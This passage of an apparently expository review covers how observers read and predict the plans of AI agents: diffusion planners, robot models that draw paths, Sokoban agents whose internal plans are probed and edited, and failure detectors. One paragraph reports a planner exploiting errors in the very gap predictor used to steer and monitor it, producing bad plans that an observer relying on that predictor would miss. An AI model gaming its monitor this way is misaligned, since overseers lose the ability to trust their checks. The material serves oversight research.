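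Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, looked for a way to detect such plans without a map of the walls. They add noise to a finished plan, let Diffuser clean it up again, and measure how far the result is from the original. The average distance over many draws of noise is the *restoration gap*:

gap(τ) = E_ε ‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖₂

σ sets the amount of noise. Diffuser should restore a feasible plan to something close to the original, because the plan resembles the recordings. If a plan goes through a wall, which resembles nothing in the recordings, the restored versions will tend to go elsewhere, for example around the wall. Suppose three restored versions of one plan are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 units from the original, and those of a second plan are 4, 5 and 6 units away. The estimated gaps are 1.0 and 5, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the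 second plan.

Lee, Kim and Choi prove that a suitable threshold keeps both false alarms and missed detections rare. The proof assumes that the network's corrections are always small for normal plans and always much larger for impossible ones, which is most of what needs to be shown. The evidence for this assumption comes from a large maze, where plans that crossed walls had larger corrections than normal plans. Plans with larger corrections also earned lower scores, and correction size tracked the scores better than two existing measures of how realistic a generated sample is.

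They then trained a network to predict the gap and used its output to steer Diffuser away from plans with a large predicted gap. A further version adds a penalty based on an *attribution map*, which shows how much each step of the plan contributes to the predicted gap. The penalty discourages plans in which a few steps contribute far more than the rest. In the stacking tasks below, a score of 100 means the robot arm completed the task.

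| Task | Diffuser | Steered by the gap | Steered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, U-shaped | 108.6 | 108.8 | 109.5 |
| Maze, medium | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Maze, large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Stacking blocks, any order | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking blocks, set order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |

The gains are largest where Diffuser produced impossible plans most often. The attribution maps are also useful to an observer by themselves. In the maze they highlighted steps that crossed a wall or turned abruptly, and in one stacking run they highlighted the movement that knocked the tower over.

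The restoration gap can miss infeasible plans and flag feasible ones, because it measures how familiar a plan is to Diffuser, which is only a proxy for feasibility. If someone closes a door that was open in all the recordings, a plan through the doorway should still restore well and get a small gap. A rare but feasible detour might get a large gap.

The other weakness appears when the planner is steered by the same predicted gap that the observer watches. Without the penalty, giving the planner a larger budget made its plans worse, which Lee, Kim and Choi attribute to plans that exploited errors in the gap predictor. An observer who relied on the predicted gap would have missed these plans. The penalty fixed this in the large maze, but a check that isn't used to train or steer the planner would be safer.

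### Robots that draw their path on the camera image

MolmoAct, a robot model from the Allen Institute for AI, displays its plan in a form that needs no decoding. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, describe how it takes a camera image and an instruction and generates three things in order: 100 tokens that encode a rough depth map of the scene, a path for the gripper, and the action. In terms of probabilities,

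p(depth, path, action) = p(depth) · p(path | depth) · p(action | depth, path)

where every term also depends on the image and the instruction. The path has at most five points. The first is the gripper's present position in the image, and the others are spread evenly over the time that remains until the end of the task. To make the training examples, a vision-language model located the gripper in every frame of the recorded demonstrations.

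A person can see at a glance which object the line leads to, but the line leaves out a lot. The demonstrations the researchers recorded themselves average 112 steps, so at the start of such a task the points are about 28 steps apart. The line is also flat and doesn't show how far the gripper is from the camera, how it is turned, or when it will close.

Ten people wrote 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, and participants then compared the lines different models drew in response. They preferred MolmoAct's lines to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and a model trained specifically to draw paths. These votes show that the lines make sense to people as answers to the instructions, but no robot had to carry them out.

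Users can also redirect the robot by drawing a line. Lee, Duan and colleagues tested this by training the model to pick up either a clean or a dirty bowl, then giving it an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl". Once MolmoAct had drawn a path towards one bowl, a user sketched a path to the other. The robot scored 75% with sketches and 42% when people tried to redirect it in words. Each condition had only 15 trials. Since 75% of 15 isn't a whole number, the score probably includes credit for partial progress, which is how the researchers graded their trials.

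This is good evidence that a sketch can redirect the robot to a different object. But a robot that took its own route to the right bowl would score just as well, so the score doesn't measure how closely the gripper follows the line. The distance D from the previous section, computed in the camera image, would measure that.

It is tempting to conclude that MolmoAct's own path must steer its actions too, but the edited line enters the model by a different route. The program paints the user's line onto the camera image, and the model then generates the action directly:

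p(action | image with line, instruction)

In this mode, the model produces no depth map or path. It learned to follow painted lines from separate training examples, about as many as it had for its normal mode. The bowl test therefore shows that the model follows lines in its input. Testing whether it also follows the path it writes itself would require changing the path tokens and leaving the image alone, as Xie and colleagues did with their robot's waypoints.

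### Newer robot models show less of the path

MolmoAct's successor has a version that reasons before acting, MolmoAct2-Think, which generates only the depth map, without a path. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, object that earlier robots were too slow to react because they had to generate hundreds of tokens or whole images before each action. MolmoAct2-Think's map is a grid of ten by ten cells, and it updates only the cells where the camera image has changed. An observer can use the map to check how the robot has judged the distances in front of it, but the map describes the present scene, so it isn't a plan in the sense used here.

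The design does make it easier to inspect the link between the depth map and the robot's movements. In each layer of the part that produces the movements, a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the information from the map. The gates start at about 0.02, so the map at first has almost no effect on the robot's actions, but further training can open them. A gate that stayed nearly shut would be a clear sign that its layer makes little use of the map. An open gate would be weaker evidence that the layer relies on the map, because the information might pass through without changing the movement.

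Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, raise another objection to readable plans, arguing that a picture of a future scene often specifies where the robot should end up but not what it should do now. Their model's plan is a set of learned numbers. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right actions from the same numbers, which makes them more likely to contain useful information. On a test with altered objects, positions, instructions and tasks, the model's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a strong robot model without such a plan. When objects had moved, the model succeeded 39.3% of the time and π0.5 26.8%. This design makes the numbers more likely to influence the action than a line on a screen is, but a person can't read them.

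### What the displays leave out

Someone supervising an agent often wants to know why it did not do something else. MuZero's full tree contains branches for other moves, but He and colleagues found that the world model is least accurate for moves the agent is unlikely to make. Across every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole), the less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted reward. They also had MuZero search without the probabilities P(a), which normally keep the search to familiar moves, so that it explored all moves evenly. With the learned model, this search failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout. A branch that appears to explain why MuZero avoided an unusual move may therefore rest on a bad prediction.

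Diffuser and MolmoAct show only one plan. If the instruction is "pick up the bowl" and there are two bowls, a line to the clean one looks the same whether the model strongly favoured it or nearly chose the other. Both models sample their plans from a probability distribution, so an observer could generate twenty plans for the same scene and draw them all. If ten lines went to each bowl, the observer would see that the model was uncertain which to pick up.

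MuZero's visit counts mostly record where the search spent its effort, though they can be mistaken for a measure of confidence. In the example above, A had four times as many visits as B, although their values were 0.6 and 0.5. MuZero picks each move with a probability proportional to n(a)^(1/T), where n(a) is the move's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 1, it plays A 80% of the time. With T = 0.25, the lowest value that Schrittwieser and colleagues used in training, it plays A 99.6% of the time. An observer therefore needs to know T as well as the visit counts to predict how often MuZero will play each move.

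Finally, each of these plans may soon be out of date. In simulated tests, MolmoAct carried out eight actions and then generated a new depth map, path and set of actions. At that rate, a 112-step task involves 14 paths, and the robot may follow only the first part of each. Recording all 14 would be more informative than recording only the first, because an observer could see when the robot changed course and how many steps ahead its earlier paths had been right.

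## Does seeing the plan make an agent's actions easier to predict?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Chung and colleagues on four game-playing agents. For each agent, they trained a separate network, the forecaster, to predict the agent's next five moves, with and without access to the agent's internal computations. Access to the plan more than doubled the forecaster's accuracy for MuZero, which searches before it moves. The gain was smaller for agents where the forecaster had access only to hidden-layer activity.

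### One puzzle and four agents

The agents play Sokoban, a puzzle on a small grid of walls and floor squares. The player moves a figure up, down, left or right and has to push four boxes onto four marked targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The figure cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless that corner is a target, the level is lost. Levels can have several solutions, so an observer who solves the puzzle still doesn't know which route the agent will take.

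| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the forecaster sees |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches with a learned world model, 100 simulations per move | The rollout that the search visited most often |
| Thinker | Tries out moves in a learned world model, in a way it has learned for itself | All its rollouts and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC | Runs its hidden activity through the same layers several times, without a world model | The hidden activity after every pass |
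| IMPALA | Turns the picture into a move in a single pass, without a world model | The hidden activity of the last picture-processing layer |

Nobody can tell in advance which rollout Thinker will act on, so the forecaster sees all of them. DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) plays better when it has more time to compute, and its designers argued that it had learned to plan. IMPALA shows no such signs of planning, which makes it a useful comparison.

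Chung and colleagues trained each agent on 25 million moves. They then recorded up to 50,000 further moves to train the forecaster and 10,000 to test it. The forecaster always received the current picture and the move the agent was about to make, and in the baseline condition it received nothing else.

The forecaster had to predict the agent's next five actions in order, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and the forecaster had to estimate the probability that the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored the predictions about the square by F1, which is high only if most predicted visits happen and the forecaster predicts most of the visits that do happen.

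### What the plan added

With 50,000 training examples, the forecaster predicted all five of MuZero's actions 40% of the time from the picture and the current move alone, and 87% of the time when it also saw the rollout. If errors at the five steps were independent, the accuracy per step would be the fifth root of these figures:

0.40^(1/5) ≈ 0.83

0.87^(1/5) ≈ 0.97

By this calculation, the plan reduced the error per step from about 17% to about 3%. Real errors are not independent, since a forecaster that predicts the wrong route around a box will probably get several moves in a row wrong. Even so, 83% (without the plan) and 97% (with it) are still the geometric average chances of predicting the next move correctly after predicting all the earlier ones correctly.

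The 87% is the accuracy of a trained network that has seen both the board and the rollout, so it doesn't measure how often MuZero plays the five moves in its rollout. The baseline's task was also hard, because it had to learn from 50,000 examples what MuZero computes with 100 simulations per move. A bigger forecaster with more examples might narrow the gap. Each agent always took its most probable action, which makes it easier to predict than an agent that chooses at random among good moves.

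Thinker's plans improved action prediction about as much as MuZero's did. Chung and colleagues call the improvement for DRC and IMPALA moderate. IMPALA's hidden activity helped the forecaster even though IMPALA shows no sign of planning, perhaps because that activity is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The same could be true of DRC, so its improvement is not evidence of a plan.

Bush and colleagues later trained linear probes to predict DRC's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the picture of the board. They conclude that DRC organises its plans by square rather than as a list of coming moves. When it has planned several paths, it is usually unclear which one it will take first.

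Seeing the plan helped the forecaster predict the event involving the blue square for MuZero and Thinker, but seeing the hidden activity of DRC and IMPALA did not. The square never affects the reward, so training does little to make these networks track it. The forecaster predicted the event slightly better when it also received earlier layers of IMPALA, which probably retain more of the picture.

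This comparison favours the agents that plan explicitly, because Chung and colleagues trained the world models with an extra penalty for any difference between the predicted and the real picture, so that predictions would keep details such as the blue square. The original MuZero has no such penalty. Its rollouts might be just as useful for predicting its moves but much less useful for predicting whether it will cross a place that matters only to the observer.

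### Running the agent in a simulator

An observer can also predict an agent's actions without reading its plan, by running the agent in a learned world model. The agent's policy picks an action for the current picture, the world model generates the next picture, and so on for five steps. Chung and colleagues did this with DRC and IMPALA and gave the rollout to the forecaster.

With an accurate world model, the forecasters for DRC and IMPALA predicted both actions and events better than those that saw MuZero's and Thinker's plans. This makes sense, because the simulated game was almost identical to the real one.

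This method depends on an accurate world model, and the researchers then made accuracy harder to achieve in three ways. First, they shrank the world model, which then let the figure push a box through a wall and lost the blue square. Second, they made the game ignore the agent's action a quarter of the time. The world model could predict only one outcome, and the figure gradually faded from its predicted pictures. Third, they made the game display the figure up to one step away from its true position, and the figure vanished from the predicted pictures.

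Action accuracy generally fell less for the forecasters that saw plans than for those that saw simulations. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search can still choose sensible moves when its pictures are wrong, as long as its values and rewards are roughly right. A policy that receives a distorted picture may act strangely, since the picture may be unlike anything in its training. Results for the blue square were mixed. A correct list of moves helps little if the world model has the square in the wrong place.

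The researchers didn't try both methods on the same agent, which makes these results harder to interpret. They never simulated MuZero or Thinker, because these agents search ahead at every step, so a five-step simulation would need a world model that works for ten steps. The experiment doesn't show whether reading MuZero's plan is better than simulating MuZero. Shrinking the world model also changes how MuZero and Thinker play, but not how DRC and IMPALA play, since they don't use it. The three harder versions used only one trained copy of each agent, compared with three in the main experiment.

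### Beyond five moves

Five moves in one puzzle is a short horizon. If the forecaster stayed as accurate over four consecutive blocks of five moves, it would get all twenty moves right 57% of the time with the plan (0.87⁴) and less than 3% of the time without it. The 57% is probably too high, because MuZero's predictions get worse the further ahead it searches.

Most tests on longer tasks come from robotics, and they involve predicting outcomes instead of exact actions. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a robot was about to fail. Their data set has 3,180 episodes of robots handling objects, labelled with when each failure began and what kind it was. A small recurrent network reads the robot model's hidden activity step by step and raises an alarm when its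 failure score crosses a threshold. A detection counts as early only if the alarm comes no later than the failure.

That condition matters because it is much easier to recognise a failure than to predict one. Earlier detectors such as *SAFE* (2025) learned from one label per episode, so their training examples of failure included the robot groping about after it had dropped the object. Podolinsky and colleagues trained only on the steps before each failure. On tasks the detector had not seen, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned detector they compared it with.

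The threshold was also chosen to keep both false alarms and missed failures within set limits. On seen tasks, both limits held in every run where the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of such runs, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors. Someone using these alarms in a new setting can't yet rely on the stated error rate.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reviews other evidence that robot models' hidden activity carries early signs of failure. None of these signs requires the robot to have a plan. A robot doesn't plan to drop a cup, and its hidden activity before the drop may simply reflect an off-centre gripper.

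Other researchers have extended the simulation method to whole tasks. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a test of eight policies for a simulated robot arm, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%. Each policy ran from the same 300 starting situations, once in the standard simulator and once in a learned one that generated camera images in response to the policy's actions. The learned simulator ranked all eight policies correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A weaker learned simulator was off by 8.3 points on average and underestimated the three best policies' success rates by 12 to 18 points.

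A simulator can estimate a policy's success rate well and still forecast single attempts poorly. If a policy succeeds half the time, a simulator that tosses a coin for each attempt will get the overall rate about right but half of the attempts wrong. *PlayWorld* (2026) goes a little further by also comparing the kinds of failure. Its predicted success rates correlated with those of real robots at 0.88, and the mix of failures was broadly similar.

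Some impressive figures come from an easier test, in which a simulator is given the robot's actions and only has to predict their consequences. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot policies, using the actions from each policy's run. In a similar test in *DreamTrue* (2026), however, weaker simulators showed the robot completing tasks after grasps that had actually failed. Such a simulator would give an observer false confidence, particularly when the policy is poor.

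### What the agent expected to happen

A simulation can show what an agent will do without showing what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent's value estimates don't generally show this either. Yau and colleagues proved this with an example in which two branches lead to the same total reward.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out reading the route from a single value. An observer who has the agent's values for every state, and knows where each action leads, can find a route by following the best action at each step, except where actions tie. This forward simulation can't recover what the agent came to expect during training, which may differ from what really happens.

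Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record those expectations while the agent learns. Alongside the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, the program keeps a *belief map* H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action from then on. Each time the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the program updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · (1₍s,a₎ + γ · H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a))

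Here 1₍s,a₎ adds one visit to the current state and action, a\* is the best next action according to Q, α sets the size of the update, and γ gives later visits less weight. The update for Q has the same form, with the reward in place of the visit. If both tables start at zero, multiplying every expected visit by its reward and adding the results always gives exactly Q(s, a). So the map is a breakdown of the value that the agent used to choose its action.

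In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of experiences. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it greatly overestimated the chance of going over 21. A simulation with fair cards would have shown the agent stopping early but not this overestimate.

The guarantee holds only when the program stores a separate entry for every state and action. For a neural network that starts with random weights, H and Q don't match at the start, so the proof fails. The maps also grow quickly. A standard taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 state-action pairs. Each pair needs a map with an entry for every pair, which makes 9 million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues also trained networks to approximate the maps, and the networks gave plausible pictures in small tasks.

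A belief map shows everything the agent expects, side effects as well as goals, so "intended outcome" is also a loose name for its contents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter definition, in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. The paper applies this to a robot surgeon whose patient may die in the operation. Withholding surgery wouldn't become as good as operating if the patient were certain to die without it, so the surgeon didn't intend the death. A belief map would list the death among the expected states whether or not the surgeon intended it.

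### When things will happen

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when they will occur. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the value by time step instead. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 5%. The values of the two actions are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. Split over five steps, they are

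up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The entries add up to the ordinary value, but nobody can recover them from that value, for the same reason as in Yau and colleagues' example. An existing agent therefore needs further training. Towers and colleagues retrained Atari agents to predict their next 40 rewards and kept their scores at about the original level. In one scene from Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. Its predictions were confident for the rewards 6 and 15 steps away, but spread over several steps for later ones. They give a good idea of when the agent expects to score, but not of which moves it will make. They also describe the retrained agent, whose expected rewards may differ somewhat from the original's.

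Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict events that people can name, such as picking up a passenger. For each future step h, their method estimates

E_h(s, a) = P(the event happens at step h, given state s, action a and policy π)

Ignoring discounting, the method learns how often the event should happen within h steps, using its own estimate for h − 1 steps from the next state. To find how often the event should happen at step h alone, it subtracts the current state's total for h − 1 steps from its total for h steps. It doesn't generate a rollout, in which each wrong state would distort the ones after it.

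Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi that uses fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic at each move. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger only from about step 18. An observer can therefore see how one unit of fuel changes the trip before the taxi moves.

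Unlike most pictures of plans, these forecasts were checked against exact probabilities, which the researchers could compute because the game is small. For drop-offs, the typical error was about 1.4 percentage points and the largest was 12 points when the taxi took its preferred action. The largest error was 44 points for actions the taxi would not have chosen. Errors can therefore be large when an observer wants to know why the taxi didn't act differently. The typical error also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most events have a probability close to zero at most steps.

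Separate probabilities for each step also don't show which events tend to occur together. If the forecast gives a 50% chance of refuelling at step 5 and a 50% chance of a drop-off at step 10, the taxi may do only one of these on a trip, or it may do both. A set of complete rollouts would show how often both happen on the same trip.

### New surroundings

All these forecasters learn from situations similar to the ones they will predict. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

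Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even unlimited observations of an agent may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. They assume that the agent picks the action that is best according to its own world model, and that this model is right about the effects of its actions in familiar surroundings. In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure varies. Two different world models fit everything an observer could record in this clinic. The agent is then moved to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, A now works for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so the agent will choose B. Under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it will choose A. An observer can't tell from the agent's past behaviour which model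 it has.

Bellot and colleagues also derive a test, based only on observed behaviour, for whether an observer can rule out at least one action in the new setting. The test is more likely to succeed if the new condition was already common in the old setting, but it doesn't rule out any actions in the clinic.

An observer may be able to recover the agent's world model by other means. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. In principle, an observer could then run the policy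 inside the extracted model to see what outcomes the model predicts for the agent's actions. But the method requires an agent that accepts many different goals. It doesn't work on a Sokoban player with one fixed goal, so an observer has to look at that agent's hidden activity to find out what it predicts.

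## Can a plan be read from an agent that was never built to plan?

DRC, the Sokoban player without a world model, holds a plan for the rest of the level in its hidden activity. Bush and colleagues read this plan with probes and drew it as arrows on the board. When they changed the plan, the agent took a different route. Someone looking only for a list of moves would probably have missed the plan, because it doesn't take that form.

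### A memory laid out like the board

DRC's network has three layers, each with a memory that it carries over from one move to the next. The memory is an eight-by-eight grid, matching the board, with 32 numbers for each square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours with the picture of the board and a summary of the whole grid. All three layers do this three times before each move, and each round is called a *tick*. The last part of the network then turns the result into a move.

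None of these numbers is set aside for a plan. The agent learned from 250 million moves, with rewards for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, and then solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. It solves more of the harder levels if researchers make it stand still for a few moves first. These pauses, called *thinking steps*, give the network extra ticks. An agent that plans should benefit from them, but an agent doing some other kind of computation might too.

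Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To test for this, they first probe the network for concepts that a plan would need, then watch how these concepts develop while the network computes, and finally alter them to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Two labels for every square

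The researchers guessed that an agent with a grid-shaped memory would plan square by square, and chose two concepts to look for: the direction from which the figure will next enter a square, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. For each square, each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose the figure stands on square 1 of a corridor, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 4. The figure pushes the box right twice and doesn't come back. At the start, squares 2 and 3 both have the labels "figure enters from the left" and "box leaves to the right", and all the other squares have "never". After the first push, only square 3 keeps its two labels. Nobody can know the correct labels until the level is over, so a probe that gets them right is forecasting what happens up to that point, which can be more than a hundred moves away.

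The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers at one square and computes a score for each of the five labels, which takes 160 learned weights. A larger one reads a patch of three by three squares. For comparison, the researchers trained baseline probes of both sizes on the board itself. Because most squares have the label "never", a probe that always gave this answer would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels and gives each label equal weight. The averages for the second layer are:

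| What the probe reads | Where the figure enters | Where the box leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A wider view improves the baseline a lot but the probe on the memory only a little, so the memory stores information about a square mostly at that square. The baselines are a weak comparison, because a small patch of the board rarely contains a whole route. But a probe with 160 weights cannot work out a route from 32 numbers either, so the network must have computed most of the route already.

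### The plan as arrows

To draw the plan, the researchers applied the probe to all 64 squares and put an arrow wherever it predicted a direction. The probe treats every square separately, so it doesn't force neighbouring arrows to line up, but they usually form lines that lead from each box to a target. The arrows often show a complete solution within the first few moves.

The pictures contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Mistakes are more common in the figure's path than in the boxes' paths, and almost always disappear later in the level.

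Pictures from successive ticks show how a plan develops. Lines grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the first plan is to push a box down a short corridor, which would cut the figure off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In other levels, the lines from two boxes at first lead to the same target, and then one switches to another.

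Bush and colleagues also changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a new route in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only three of five. The arrows can therefore show an out-of-date plan that the agent still follows. They also appeared in levels with no figure to carry out a plan. All these levels were hand-built examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

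Over five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted what the agent later did steadily better, on average over 1,000 levels. In some specially built levels, the figure starts beside a box at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing the box onto the nearest target blocks the way to another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the pictures, the planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the first push changes once the path reaches the mouth. This is what one would expect if the extra ticks help by extending the plan.

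### The missing list of moves

As mentioned in the previous section, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict DRC's next ten moves. Those probes found little, even though they read a whole layer at once and had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probe.

This is because the arrows seldom show which route comes first. That may also be why DRC's hidden activity gave Chung and colleagues' forecaster only a moderate advantage in predicting five moves in the correct order. It is more surprising that the hidden activity didn't help predict visits to the blue square, because the memory records which squares the figure will enter. But the forecaster had to predict whether the visit would happen within five moves, and the labels have no time limit. Chung and colleagues' agent also had only a tenth as much training.

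A failed probe is weak evidence that an agent has no plan, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong kind of plan.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type of level, the figure can take either route to reach the boxes, and in the other it can push a box along either route to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200.

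The probe has learned a list of 32 weights, *w*, for each label. Adding this list to the memory at a square pushes the memory towards that label:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the figure or box started along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with random weights of similar size.

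| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long walk, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Long walk, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Long push, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Long push, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly between sets. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. But the trained weights did much better, and they also changed the rest of the plan. The researchers had edited only the first square of the long route, but a few moves later the arrows followed the entire route.

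In another experiment, the agent failed all 200 levels of a set in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. Adding a single arrow, such as one that took the figure into the corridor, let it solve levels that would otherwise have required thinking steps. This makes disturbance an even less likely explanation, because random disturbance is much less likely to make an agent better at a puzzle than to send it on a detour.

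### Finding the plan without a probe

A probe combines all 32 numbers at a square, so it doesn't show which of them make up the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through the numbers one by one in another trained copy of DRC. Its three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each a grid with one number per square. Many had a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right.

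The researchers labelled 20 channels as representing the movements of boxes, 10 as representing those of the figure, and 29 as combining several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, 8 hold the next move, 8 mainly mark where things are, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed. The plan contains some information about timing, but not a full order of moves.

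To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the other channels. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which still caused a drop of 41.3%. Most of the memory the agent needs for hard levels is in the path channels, but the 10.5% drop shows that some useful information is stored elsewhere.

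They also edited channels to change the move the agent was about to make, and tested this on 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the figure's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and figure | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Paths of the figure | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Figure movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

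The score for the figure's paths is low partly because these channels matter only when the figure isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one. Editing the channels directly worked better than using a probe, especially for the figure's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The 20.7% doesn't contradict the high success rates in Bush and colleagues' long-walk levels, because those levels offered a ready alternative route and the researchers repeated the edit at every step.

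### How the plan grows and shrinks

Because the path channels are so easy to read, the researchers could trace how the network builds a plan from the weights that connect them. A *kernel* is a small table of weights that determines how the value at a square depends on the values around it. Leaving out several steps, the update of a "box right" channel R at column x looks like this:

R_new(x) = a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) + input(x)

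The input is positive near boxes and targets, where a route can start or end. The weight *a* extends a route forwards (to the right), and *b* extends it backwards from a target. Other kernels pass values between channels for different directions, which lets the route turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Taufeeque and colleagues call all of them *plan extension kernels*.

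The input is negative at a wall, and the same kernels that extended the route carry the negative value back along it, erasing the dead end square by square. In a large test level, a route growing backwards from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative value weakened the route back to the last junction, and an alternative grew from there. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this test across 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Flipping the value prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones.

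Short-term values also fade because the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. If a box has two possible routes, this suppression soon turns a small initial lead for one into a clear choice. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed in the plan.

This mechanism also explains why the agent normally takes short routes. Each step slightly reduces its reward, but the path channels don't seem to record how long a route is. The agent usually takes a short route because the two ends of a short route meet first. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer route, which reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares missing and the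 shorter one had two, the agent took the shorter route. An observer who had only seen the agent play would probably have concluded that it prefers short routes, and so would have predicted the first test wrongly.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but the goal is narrower than the term might suggest, since they traced a way of connecting boxes to targets.

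Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, long routes faded before they were complete. In one family of winding levels, the agent failed whenever the board was larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve these levels on boards up to 25 by 25.

### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are one gap, and how the agent decides when to switch between boxes is another. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it times these switches, so an observer who can see every path channel may still not know which box it will push next. Small changes that seem irrelevant, such as moving the figure by one square, can also change which plan the agent follows.

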